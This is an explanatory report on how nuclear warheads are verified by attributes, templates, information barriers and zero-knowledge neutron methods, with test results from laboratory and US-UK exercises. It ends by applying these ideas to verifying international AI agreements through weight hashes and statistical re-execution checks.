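# Nuclear warhead verification by template and attribute as a model for verifying AI

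## How can an inspector confirm a warhead without learning its design?

Nuclear warhead verification means confirming that an object a state declares to be a nuclear warhead really is one. Scientists at weapons laboratories in the United States, Russia and elsewhere have developed methods for it since the late 1980s. The state that presents the warhead is the host, and the party that checks the claim is the inspector. A check strong enough to convince the inspector may also reveal how the host builds its weapons, which is secret, and weakening the check to protect that secret may leave it unconvincing. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would face much the same problem, and people who design such agreements have begun to look for solutions in the nuclear work.

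An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers set the weights by training, in which computers adjust them using very large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. An AI host would want to hide the weights, because anyone who copied them would have the model. It would also want to hide its training methods, its training data and whatever its users type in. AI papers usually call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".

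### Why each item must be genuine

Past treaties between the United States and Russia avoided this problem by concentrating on delivery vehicles, the missiles and bombers that carry warheads (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). New START, the last agreement that limited the two countries' arsenals, expired in February 2026. It did not cover warheads in storage, tactical weapons or retired weapons. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) expect the next stage of arms control to account for the warheads themselves and possibly to reduce their number. This would be harder to verify because a stored warhead is a fairly small object in a closed container, which satellites can't see as they can a missile silo.

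A treaty that gives a state credit for each warhead it dismantles also gives it a reason to hand over a fake and keep the weapon. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of fake. In a compositional hoax, the state replaces some material with a substitute or alters its mix of isotopes (forms of one element that differ in their number of neutrons). In a geometrical hoax, it keeps the materials but changes the structure. Cheating matters more as arsenals shrink. Mayhew and colleagues point out that a violation involving 10 percent of 100 warheads has far graver consequences than one involving 10 percent of 4,000.

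No nuclear-armed state is likely to let inspectors open the container and look inside, so they measure the radiation coming from it instead. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials at the core of a warhead, emit gamma rays and neutrons, and a detector a few metres away can count those that escape. Each isotope emits gamma rays at particular energies, so inspectors can identify the material from a spectrum, a chart of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy.

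Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, note that gamma-ray spectra reflect an object's mass and geometry as well as its isotopes, and that an analyst could use such measurements to reverse engineer the weapon. Mass and geometry affect the spectrum because materials absorb gamma rays, and the amount absorbed depends on the energy of the rays. According to Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, 2.4 millimetres of plutonium stops half of the gamma rays at 600 keV (thousand electronvolts), while 0.1 millimetres stops half at 150 keV. The number of gamma rays that escape at each energy therefore depends on the shape of the metal and on whatever surrounds it.

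Kowitt and colleagues list the ratio of explosive yield to mass and miniaturisation techniques among the information that could leak. A rival could use this information to model the host's weapons, and a state or group without nuclear weapons could use it to build some sooner. The inspector also has reason to avoid learning the design. Göttsche and Kirchner point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-armed members from helping others build weapons and the other members from accepting such help.

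### Attributes

One way out is to ask only a few questions about the object, and to choose them so that the answers give away nothing secret. An attribute is an agreed property, such as plutonium mass above a threshold, that an item must show before the inspector accepts it. Kane, Lemley and colleagues, in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (2000), discussed six that specialists had suggested by then, all of them about plutonium:

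- Plutonium is present.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is that of weapons-grade material, which contains little plutonium-240.
- The mass of plutonium exceeds a threshold.
- The plutonium has the declared age. Americium-241 builds up in plutonium over time, so its quantity dates the last chemical separation.
- Plutonium oxide is absent (or present, if the host has declared oxide). Weapons use the metal.
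- The plutonium lies symmetrically in its container, neither concentrated at a point nor widely spread.

The host and the inspector negotiate a value or range of values for each attribute. For example, Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes a Russian-built system that tested for the presence of plutonium, a mass above 2 kilograms and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The two sides also need an acceptance rule, which turns several results into one verdict. The simplest rule accepts an item only if it passes every test.

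Thresholds provide most of the protection for a warhead's design. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) say that a sensitive quantity becomes an attribute when the equipment compares it with a threshold and reports only the result. An inspector can then learn that an item holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium without learning whether it holds 3 or 6.

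The same vagueness makes cheating easier. Warhead designs differ, so a single range has to cover every design in the agreement, and its limits must be far enough from the true values not to disclose them. Undeclared shielding can also make the measured mass of plutonium smaller than the real one, which Göttsche and Kirchner suggest may be why at least one initiative set its threshold as low as 500 grams. Yan and Glaser cite a declassified American statement that 4 kilograms of plutonium is, hypothetically, enough for one nuclear explosive. A host could pass a 500-gram test with an eighth of that amount and keep the rest. The other five attributes would make the fraud more laborious, but a nuclear-armed state already has metallic plutonium of the right grade and age.

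Kane and colleagues concluded that the six attributes could provide only limited assurance. They described the original idea, that unclassified values alone would separate weapons from purpose-built fakes, as a "naïve hope". They also took the lack of an attribute for highly enriched uranium as a sign that uranium was difficult to verify. Uranium is harder to verify with a passive detector because even a little shielding hinders analysis of its gamma rays.

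### Templates

A template is a stored measurement of a trusted reference item, against which the equipment compares later items. The parties have to negotiate the method of comparison but not any values. Kane and colleagues give two reasons why the comparison can be much stricter than an attribute test. The inspector never sees the numbers, so the parties do not have to find an unclassified figure for any of them. Each type of warhead also has its own template, so no range has to cover several designs.

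The size of the parts inside a warhead is more useful in a template than as an attribute. A gamma-ray detector with a narrow field of view could take readings at several points along the container and record where the radiation rises and falls, which shows how large the plutonium component is and where it sits. As an attribute, this is nearly worthless because the parties could openly agree only that the component is bigger than a point and smaller than its container. With a template, the equipment could compare the whole profile closely without disclosing any dimensions. A cheat would then have to reproduce the spatial pattern and the energy spectrum at once.

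In *Template Measurement Approach*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, Tewell (2014) warned that finding out how tight the matching tolerance can be would require measurements on a large population of like and unlike items.

If the host supplies a dummy as the reference item, every dummy built the same way will match it, and a precise comparison will only make the false result more convincing. Brubaker (2019) notes in *Warhead confirmation techniques and considerations* that the method needs one known warhead to start from. The inspector therefore needs a way to establish that the first item is real. Kane and colleagues proposed measuring weapons in the field or as they leave deployment, presuming that at least some of the devices at a deployment site would be working weapons. A state that relies on its missiles to deter attack has little reason to put dummies on them. Kane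 and colleagues also considered deriving the reference statistically from many stored items of one declared type. That seems weaker, since it shows that the items resemble one another but not that they are warheads.

Unlike attribute systems, template systems must then keep the reference data unaltered between inspections, perhaps for years, in a place where the inspector cannot read them and the host cannot change them.

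An inspection can combine attributes and templates, because the equipment can use the same raw measurements for both. Kane and colleagues modelled their combination on the two levels of checking that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for civil nuclear material. In their scheme, inspectors would run quick attribute tests on some items to see whether they are roughly as declared, and would use template comparisons to resolve anomalies and to deter anyone from presenting a fake good enough to pass the quick test. Tewell also listed attributes among the ways to establish a template. If the candidate for the reference item fails a plutonium test, inspectors should not use its signature as the template. Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit an agreement covering many items of one type, and that attributes suit an agreement covering different types with common features.

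### The information barrier

Attribute and template systems both collect data that the host regards as secret, so they need an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The barrier consists of equipment and procedures that process the measurements and release only an agreed result, usually pass or fail. The inspector might see only a green or red light.

The barrier has to satisfy two people with opposite worries. Certification is the host's assurance that the equipment leaks no secrets. Equipment authentication is the inspector's assurance that the equipment reports truthfully. (Arms-control papers often say just "authentication", and some use the same word for confirming the warhead itself.)

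Certification covers more than the display. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) identifies power supplies, stray radio emissions and error messages as possible routes by which data might cross the barrier unnoticed. It also includes the film badges that record visitors' radiation doses, since each badge is a small radiation detector that leaves the room with its wearer. Equipment authentication, by contrast, has to rule out a hidden switch that could let the host turn the light green whatever the detector had measured.

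Either assurance is fairly easy to obtain alone. According to a 2012 paper by MacArthur and colleagues, the two conflict because each party wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. Whoever has it last could tamper with it, the inspector to leak secret information or the host to add a hidden switch that fakes the result. They suggested that the host certify several identical copies, after which the inspector would pick one at random for the measurement and take another home to test at leisure. The inspector would never open the copy that had measured the warhead, but a host that tampered with any copy would risk the inspector taking that one home.

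The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), a template system from Sandia, protects both the host and the inspector. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a welded steel box containing two computers separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer reads the detector and handles the classified data, while the "black" computer runs a keypad and a small screen. Once measurement of an item begins, the two exchange only whole-number codes, each of which calls up a fixed message, so the red computer cannot send a spectrum to the screen. To help the inspector detect tampering, a scanner can find holes in the box and recognise the random crystal patterns in its welds, which would reveal a substituted box. The host and the inspector each contribute a random number to the cryptographic key that signs the template, and neither can work out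 the key from one number alone.

TRIS reduces a gamma spectrum to the total counts in a small number of energy bands, called bins. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of bins at 16, though Sandia's own 2001 paper describes 17. This coarse summary can still tell warhead types apart, which helps the host because the equipment needs to hold less secret data. It does not settle whether the equipment can be trusted. No information barrier had passed equipment authentication when Glaser and colleagues wrote, and some physicists have turned to zero-knowledge methods, which try to avoid recording the secret at all.

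### A template check, worked through

Glaser and colleagues published a complete protocol based on the same principle as TRIS. It records the template on a 1950s-style punched card so that the secret is never stored permanently in electronic memory.

Working in private, the host first measures one of its own warheads and sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy bins, each 250 keV wide, covering 0 to 3,000 keV. It scales the counts to a total of 262,144 (2 to the power of 18), and the 12 scaled counts are the template. The host then punches the template into the card, which holds 512 bits, each a hole or no hole. Each bin takes 24 bits, for a total of 288. Another 208 bits are padding that the host fills as it likes, and the remaining 16 are a checksum that catches reading errors.

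With the inspector now present, the inspection device reads the card and displays its hash, a string of 128 characters computed from the card's contents by a public formula called SHA3-512. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the card, or to make a different card with the same hash. The string serves as a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of secret data that the host publishes so that it cannot later change the data unnoticed. Some AI proposals would use hashes of model weights in the same way. Without the padding, an inspector who knew roughly what warhead spectra look like could guess the template by hashing plausible ones until one produced the same string.

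The hash fixes the template even if the template is false, so the device next measures a trusted item, which the inspector might choose from the front section of a ballistic missile. If the item matches the card, both parties accept the card and its hash as valid. This measurement would expose a host that had punched in a dummy's signature, because the host committed to the numbers before the device measured the real warhead.

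At every later inspection, the host brings the card, the device displays the hash, and the inspector checks it against the one on record. The device then measures the candidate item until it has recorded 262,144 counts, and shows pass or fail. The measurement takes two to three minutes at a typical rate of 2,000 counts a second.

The host may also choose to reveal part of the card by covering it with a mask that leaves certain bits visible. These bits can prove, for example, that a bin holds fewer than 8,192 counts. Such limits can help confirm attributes, including bounds on the mass of plutonium, so a single card can support both template and attribute checks.

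The verdict comes from a standard statistical test:

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the count in bin i for the item under inspection, Tᵢ is the template's count for the same bin, and the sum runs over all 12 bins. Radioactive decay is random, so the same object gives slightly different counts each time it is measured. The usual scatter in a bin is about the square root of the expected count, and the formula scales each deviation by that scatter. Since the counts always add up to the same total, only 11 of the 12 can vary freely, and a genuine item scores about 11 on average. Glaser and colleagues used a threshold of 30, which a genuine item exceeds by chance about once in 1,000 measurements. When they measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, every score was well below 30.

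A hypothetical example shows how sensitive the test is. Suppose two bins of the template hold 40,000 counts each, and a fake produces 2.5% more in one and 2.5% fewer in the other. Each bin is off by 1,000 counts, which adds 1,000²/40,000 = 25 to the score. The two bins together add 50 to the roughly 11 expected from noise, so the score is about 61, twice the threshold, and the item fails. If the shift is only 1%, each bin is off by 400 counts and adds 4, so the score is about 19 and the fake would usually pass.

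Counting for longer would expose the smaller shift. With four times as many counts in every bin, a 1% shift adds 32 to the score instead of 8. But genuine warheads of one type vary slightly in manufacture, material and age, and longer counting would also expose this variation, which raises the score just as fraud does. TRIS allows for typical isotopic differences before it computes its own score. Glaser and colleagues leave the threshold and the rules for remeasuring an item that fails to negotiation.

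## How well have the methods worked in tests, and what remains unsolved?

Mayhew and colleagues call the existing attribute and template systems "somewhat mature", but report that as of April 2026 none had been used under an actual agreement to confirm that an object is a warhead. The evidence on their performance comes from laboratory experiments and from exercises between friendly governments.

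### What treaties have measured

Treaty inspectors have used radiation detectors to answer easier questions. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose canister could have hidden an SS-20. Inspectors could tell the two apart with a neutron detector outside the closed canister, because the SS-20's three warheads gave off a different pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's single warhead.

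Inspectors used this measurement to distinguish between two known missiles. They could assume the warheads were real because the Soviet Union had nothing to gain from putting a fake one on an SS-25. New START later let inspectors use neutron detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was non-nuclear, which is also much easier than confirming that an object is a warhead.

Treaties have not become steadily stricter about verification. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo point out in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that the 1991 START treaty had elaborate verification provisions, its 2002 successor had none, and New START brought them back in 2010.

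### Prototype equipment

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, a 1969 US government report on trial dismantlements found that even the least intrusive inspection would reveal many classified details.

Brookhaven National Laboratory began work in the late 1980s on one of the first information barriers, the Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET). The US National Nuclear Security Administration's history of British-American work (NNSA, 2017) describes a simple microprocessor running open code, which Brookhaven designed so that both sides could inspect it. CIVET compared the strengths of individual gamma-ray lines and showed which objects were identical. Kütt and Glaser class it as an attribute system, but the same hardware could in principle compare templates or check attributes, depending on the software.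 CIVET's designers relied on encryption with two keys to stop either party from reading or changing the template.

Later American equipment was more complicated. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to place surplus weapons material under the agency's verification. American researchers built a system for it that measured six attributes with a gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter. Four computers collected the data and a fifth combined them, so an inspector would have had to check all five. The system's successor used a single computer, but it ran a version of Windows XP. When the initiative ended, the three parties had worked out possible approaches only for plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues attribute its end to a loss of political momentum and to unresolved questions about how to authenticate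 equipment and what would count as irreversible.

The best evidence on real weapons comes from the United States and Britain, which may share classified nuclear information under a 1958 agreement. If a barrier failed during a joint test, the secret would reach only people authorised to have it. In 2003 their specialists measured classified British objects without knowing what they were, using CIVET, the template system TRIS and several other instruments. They did the same with American objects in 2005, and the hosts identified each object only after the teams had reached their conclusions. Each technique confirmed some but not all of the declared attributes. A 2010 trial of five techniques that fire radiation into an object had a similar result.

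NNSA concluded that a combination of techniques could be very robust, but warned that combining them might also release classified information. Its history describes these results but gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how often the instruments would pass a fake or reject a real warhead.

### The dismantlement exercise of 2010-2011

The two countries then rehearsed a whole inspection. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how Britain played the host, "Avalonia", and the United States played the inspector, "Tachonia". The teams spent about 18 months negotiating an agreement and its procedures. In November 2011 the Americans visited a working weapons facility at Burghfield in England, where the British dismantled a realistic mock-up containing real fissile material and simulated explosives. Cameras, seals, tamper-indicating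 panels and radiation detectors surrounded the work area so that nobody could remove or swap material unnoticed.

The teams showed that they could run such a regime in a working facility, but they lost confidence in each other. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell's explanation. The inspectors did not expect to justify how they authenticated equipment or why they rejected a device, but the hosts expected an equal say, because a badly handled check could make an honest country look as if it were cheating. The inspectors found the hosts' requests for reasons "intrusive and controlling", and when they refused to explain, the hosts began to doubt their sincerity.

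Something similar had happened in 2006, when British visitors toured Pantex, the American weapons plant. Staff there gave scripted answers to avoid disclosing anything by accident, and the visitors at first wondered whether they were real staff. The two countries were close allies, and this was a rehearsal with no weapons at stake, so rivals would presumably become suspicious sooner and with more reason.

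### Why equipment authentication is the main obstacle

The exercise also highlighted the conflict between certification and equipment authentication. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser trace it to who supplies the equipment. Project participants usually conclude that the host would have to supply it. Certification is then fairly straightforward, but the inspector must examine the host's machine in the host's building, perhaps with the host's tools. Testing the machine on known objects beforehand may not reveal a hidden switch, and once it has held secret data, the inspector can no longer take it apart.

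Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no information barrier had been successfully authenticated. They knew of one partial precedent, in which the United States certified a barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors without security clearances. The demonstration showed that the Americans trusted the barrier to keep their secret, but the visitors could not authenticate it and so had no independent reason to believe the result.

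More recent work does not appear to have changed this. Mayhew and colleagues mention no successful authentication in their 2026 survey and still list it as something a future system must achieve. Research continues, and in 2026 Kowitt and colleagues described an analogue information barrier. The United Nations has begun to set up a group of experts on disarmament verification, which should start work in 2027.

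One possible remedy is for both countries to develop the equipment together from the start, as the United States and Britain have tried to do with a radiation portal monitor. *Designing Protocols* proposes another, in which the inspector supplies the barrier and never gets it back. The host runs the inspection in front of the inspector and commits to the results before either side relies on them. The host then examines the barrier, and may test it to destruction. It releases the results once it is satisfied that the barrier works as claimed, because a dishonest inspector could have programmed the barrier to send a secret through its sequence of passes and fails.

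Kütt and Glaser built a template system around a computer simple enough to understand completely, the Apple IIe. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its entire circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. The computer's limited power leaves little room for hidden software. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s built a flaw into the processor to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet designed.

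The old computer performed as well as a modern detector system on small radioactive sources. It eases concerns about the processor more than concerns about the rest of the apparatus, because Kütt and Glaser had to add a power supply and a circuit that turns detector pulses into numbers, and an inspector would have to check these too. Glaser and colleagues mention that a host might hide a radiation source nearby to upset the detector's calibration, which no processor could prevent.

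### Measuring without recording the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a different solution in *Nature* in 2014. It is based on the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their equipment never records the secret, so it doesn't need a barrier to hide it.

The method makes a neutron radiograph, which is like an X-ray image but made with neutrons. Dense parts of the warhead block more of the neutron beam, so fewer neutrons reach the detectors behind them. The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which remains until someone compresses the gel. The host can therefore put bubbles into a detector before the inspection, and the later exposure adds to them.

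Let N_max be the number of bubbles a detector would collect if nothing stood in the beam, and N_ref the number it collects behind a genuine warhead. The host preloads each detector with the complement:

preload = N_max − N_ref

A genuine item in the beam adds N_ref, which brings the total to N_max at every position. For example, if N_max is 1,200 and the warhead lets through 500 at some point, the preload there is 700. A fake that lets through 650 at that point would bring the total to 1,350. The image is therefore flat for a matching item and shows a visible pattern for a different one.

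Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection would run:

1. The parties agree on N_max and on a statistical test. The host makes the detectors, and the inspector takes some of them home to check.
2. The host privately prepares one preloaded set for each item, including a trusted reference warhead, for every angle and neutron energy that the inspector might request.
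3. The inspector names an angle and an energy, and the host brings out the matching sets.
4. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which item.
5. The host exposes the items while both parties monitor the neutron source.
6. They count the bubbles and apply the test. The inspector then has some detectors cleared and exposed again to confirm that they work.

The random choice in step 4 can catch a host that prepares a false preload to match a false warhead. Suppose one of two items is fake and the host has prepared a matching set for each. The inspector can assign the sets in two ways, one producing two flat images and the other producing none, so the host escapes with probability 1/2. Preparing two identical sets would be worse for the host, because one item would be certain to mismatch.

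If the host must prepare new sets for each round and the inspector chooses at random each time, passing one round does not help a cheating host pass the next. It passes two rounds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 and k rounds with probability 2^-k, so its chance of passing ten is about 1 in 1,000. This assumes that a mismatch always shows and that the host cannot predict the inspector's choices.

A larger group needs fewer rounds. With 25 items and one reference, a host that hides a single fake and prepares one preload to match it has only a 1 in 26 chance that the two are paired. If a mismatch goes unnoticed with probability β, a host presenting n items escapes detection in one round with probability at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n). For ten items and a β of 0.1, this is 0.19, and three independent rounds would reduce it to about 0.7%. The same limit applies to a host that replaces everything except the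 reference with identical fakes. That host only needs the one genuine preload to be paired with the reference, and it has much more to gain.

### Why the counting noise need not leak the design

A flat average would not protect the secret if the random scatter around it varied with the design. Neutron counts follow the Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the square of the typical scatter) equals the mean. Suppose the host could put exactly 700 bubbles in the detector from the example above. The total would average 1,200, but its scatter would be only about √500, or 22, because the only part that varied would be the count of neutrons that passed through the warhead, which averages 500. After enough repetitions, an inspector could work out the 500 from the scatter.

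The host avoids this by using neutrons for the preload too, so that the preload count also varies randomly. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the total has a variance of 700 + 500 = 1,200. Its standard deviation is about 35 at every position, however many neutrons the warhead lets through. The inspector could have produced equivalent numbers by drawing them at random, and so learns nothing from the real ones.

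In practice the host has to estimate N_ref from its own radiographs, and any error in the estimate would recur in every preload based on it. Over many inspections, the error could become detectable despite the noise. Philippe and colleagues say the host can make the error as small as it likes by taking more radiographs beforehand.

### The Princeton and MIT experiments

Philippe and colleagues tested the comparison at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They hid the cubes under a hood, placed seven detectors behind them, and used one angle and one neutron energy. They tested each arrangement ten times and added up the counts, for an N_max of 1,191. Each exposure lasted about four minutes, so each item needed roughly 40 minutes of beam time. A genuine item should score about 7 on their test.

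| Item under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item scores at least this |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Cubes reversed from left to right | 453.4 | Below one in a trillion |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | 132.7 and 87.8 | Below one in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The first three fakes were obvious, but the last was marginal and would have passed at the one-in-1,000 false-alarm rate that Glaser and colleagues used for their punched-card template. A threshold just strict enough to reject it would also reject 1.3% of genuine items, so an inspection of 26 genuine items would have about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. Using more neutrons would make it easier to distinguish fakes from genuine items. The experiment did not include plutonium or uranium.

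Another weakness of neutron radiographs is that a cheat could choose substitute materials that block fast neutrons in the same way as the real ones. The Princeton group's answer is to repeat the test at several neutron energies. To avoid the problem, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs gamma rays at energies specific to its isotope and then re-emits them.

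In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) sent a beam of gamma rays through each test object and into a foil containing the same isotopes. The more uranium the object held, the fewer gamma rays of the right energies reached the foil, and the weaker the foil's glow at those energies. In a real inspection, the inspector would compare the foil's glow for a candidate with its glow for the reference, but could not convert either into an amount of uranium because the host would keep the foil's make-up secret.

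The test used depleted uranium between plastic layers as a stand-in for a warhead, and four fakes in which lead replaced half or all of the uranium. With about an hour of measurement per object, the three fakes with no uranium differed from the reference by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations. The fake with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6, and a repeat measurement of the genuine object differed by 1.7. An alarm threshold of 3 standard deviations would have caught all four fakes and passed the genuine object, but a threshold of 5 would have missed the half substitution.

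Both experiments are encouraging, but each tested only one genuine match, so they give little evidence of how often real warheads would fail the test. Real warheads are also much thicker than MIT's test objects. Vavrek and colleagues estimated that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million would need 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle for one uranium design and about five hours for the hardest plutonium design. They acknowledge that their method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the spectrum and might infer something from several lines together. Extra plates of warhead material in the beam would limit the inference to an upper bound.

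### Sandia's criticisms

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues report a Sandia National Laboratories panel's review of the 2014 proposal. The panel liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which it thought could reduce the need to authenticate equipment, but found that the comparison with cryptography "breaks down quickly". A computer can easily repeat a challenge many times, whereas each neutron measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. The panel doubted that inspectors could make more than a few tens of measurements per object. Testing a large group together partly addresses this objection.

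The panel's worry about failed tests is harder to answer. The result is flat only when everything matches, and anything else exposes part of the preload. A slightly misplaced warhead would leave its outlines in the image. If the neutron source did not run, the detectors would show the entire preload, from which the inspector could calculate the radiograph. Information leaked by even small misalignments could add up over many inspections that all appeared to pass. The panel also expected inspectors to want proof that the equipment rejects fakes, but showing them a rejection would risk exposing the secret. It suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector could see that some counts were wrong but not where. It remained unclear whether the spread of those counts would still reveal anything.

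Peter Marleau, the panel's lead author, later developed CONFIDANTE, a system that uses no preloads. In R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017), Sandia describes a single neutron detector inside a rotating cylinder, with one object on each side. The pattern of openings on one half of the cylinder is the inverse of the pattern on the other. If the objects are identical, one side always makes up for what the other blocks, so the detector counts at a constant rate. The inspector can run the detector and watch the data live.

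In a test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide gave a constant rate and two different objects did not. Misalignment could still reveal outlines, so Marleau suggested reducing the data to a single number that nobody could turn back into an image.

### The reference warhead

Like every other method that works by comparison, CONFIDANTE still needs a trusted reference item, which Sandia calls a "golden" warhead. Marleau and colleagues saw no way to avoid this requirement.

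Like Kane and colleagues, Vavrek and colleagues would take the reference from a deployed weapon, in their case after an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site. But they leave the full solution open because it would depend on classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. The proposal also does not help with warhead types that have left service, since no deployed missile carries them.

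TRIS needs the reference warhead only once, to record a template, but the 2014 zero-knowledge protocol needs it at every inspection. The parties would have to keep the warhead under seal and surveillance between inspections, perhaps for years, and the host would have to set aside one weapon of each type.

Some specialists would begin with records and tracking instead. Mayhew and colleagues describe the Warhead Passport, a scheme in which states declare the type and location of each warhead, and seals and sensors show whether it has left the monitored sites. The scheme relies on the enormous effort a state would need to invent a history consistent with what foreign intelligence agencies already know, and it does not establish that any container holds a warhead. A long record could help inspectors choose a reference item, but it would have to begin well before they needed one.

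## What would be matched or measured in an AI agreement?

An AI agreement could restrict which models a host trains, which it deploys, or what it uses them for. Under a registration rule, the host would list its powerful models and run no others. Under an approval rule, a model could go into wide use only after passing tests. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of testing whether a new model would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and delaying its release until the risk is manageable. Other rules could ban certain military uses or dangerous abilities. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) suggests requiring developers to stop training a large model once its skill at cyberattacks reaches a set level.

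Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The dialogue is meant to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the next round was due in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Neither measure limits what a country may build, so neither gives an inspector anything to check. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) have begun the step before inspection, turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone could check.

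Several authors draw on nuclear verification, but mostly not on warhead confirmation. Baker reviews the inspections behind non-proliferation, arms-limitation and test-ban treaties. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, cites civil nuclear safeguards and the START missile inspections. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, come closest to warhead confirmation by citing the neutron detectors that distinguished SS-20 from SS-25 missiles. The pairing of AI checks with templates and attributes below is this report's interpretation, and none of these authors proposes it.

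### Matching a registered model

A registered model resembles a template. The host would commit to the approved weights by hash, as it does to the punched-card template, and any file it presented later would have to produce the same hash. This comparison needs no tolerance, because copies of a file are identical, whereas two warheads of the same type are not. But even a routine update would change the hash and require a new registration.

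The hash identifies a file but does not show that this file is the one answering users. Re-execution can provide that evidence. The host records the model's inputs and outputs, and the inspector picks some entries at random. A computer then runs the registered weights on the same inputs and compares the outputs with the record. Because the re-run needs both the weights and the users' data, it would have to happen in an audit environment that releases only an agreed verdict.

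Honest re-runs do not always match, because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. GPUs, the chips that run AI models, add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a tiny numerical difference can change which token the model chooses, after which the texts diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its top-ranked token.

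### Statistical comparison

Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the recorded tokens stray from the expected ones. Models usually add random noise when they choose tokens, so the host and the inspector share the seed from which the computer generates that noise. The inspector's computer gives each possible token a score, which is the model's own score ℓ plus the noise g multiplied by a setting T, called the temperature. The token with the highest total should be the one in the host's record. If it is not, the test computes the gap:

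gap = (ℓ_best + T·g_best) − (ℓ_claimed + T·g_claimed)

Suppose the re-run gives "cat" a total of 5.02 and "dog" 5.00, and the host's record has "dog". Rounding could explain this gap of 0.02, but it could hardly explain the gap of 2.02 that a recorded token with a total of 3.00 would leave. The test averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

That threshold depends on how much honest runs vary, much as the chi-squared threshold depends on the counting noise of a genuine warhead. Karvonen and colleagues measured this variation by running Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on several combinations of hardware and software. They then changed one setting at a time and tried to detect the change while holding false alarms to 1%. For example, they stored the weights with only 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run but less accurate.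 The test separated this version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). For the two smaller models, detecting a subtler compression of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method adds no computation for the host, and the inspector's computer can process finished text faster than a model can write it, often three to five times as fast.

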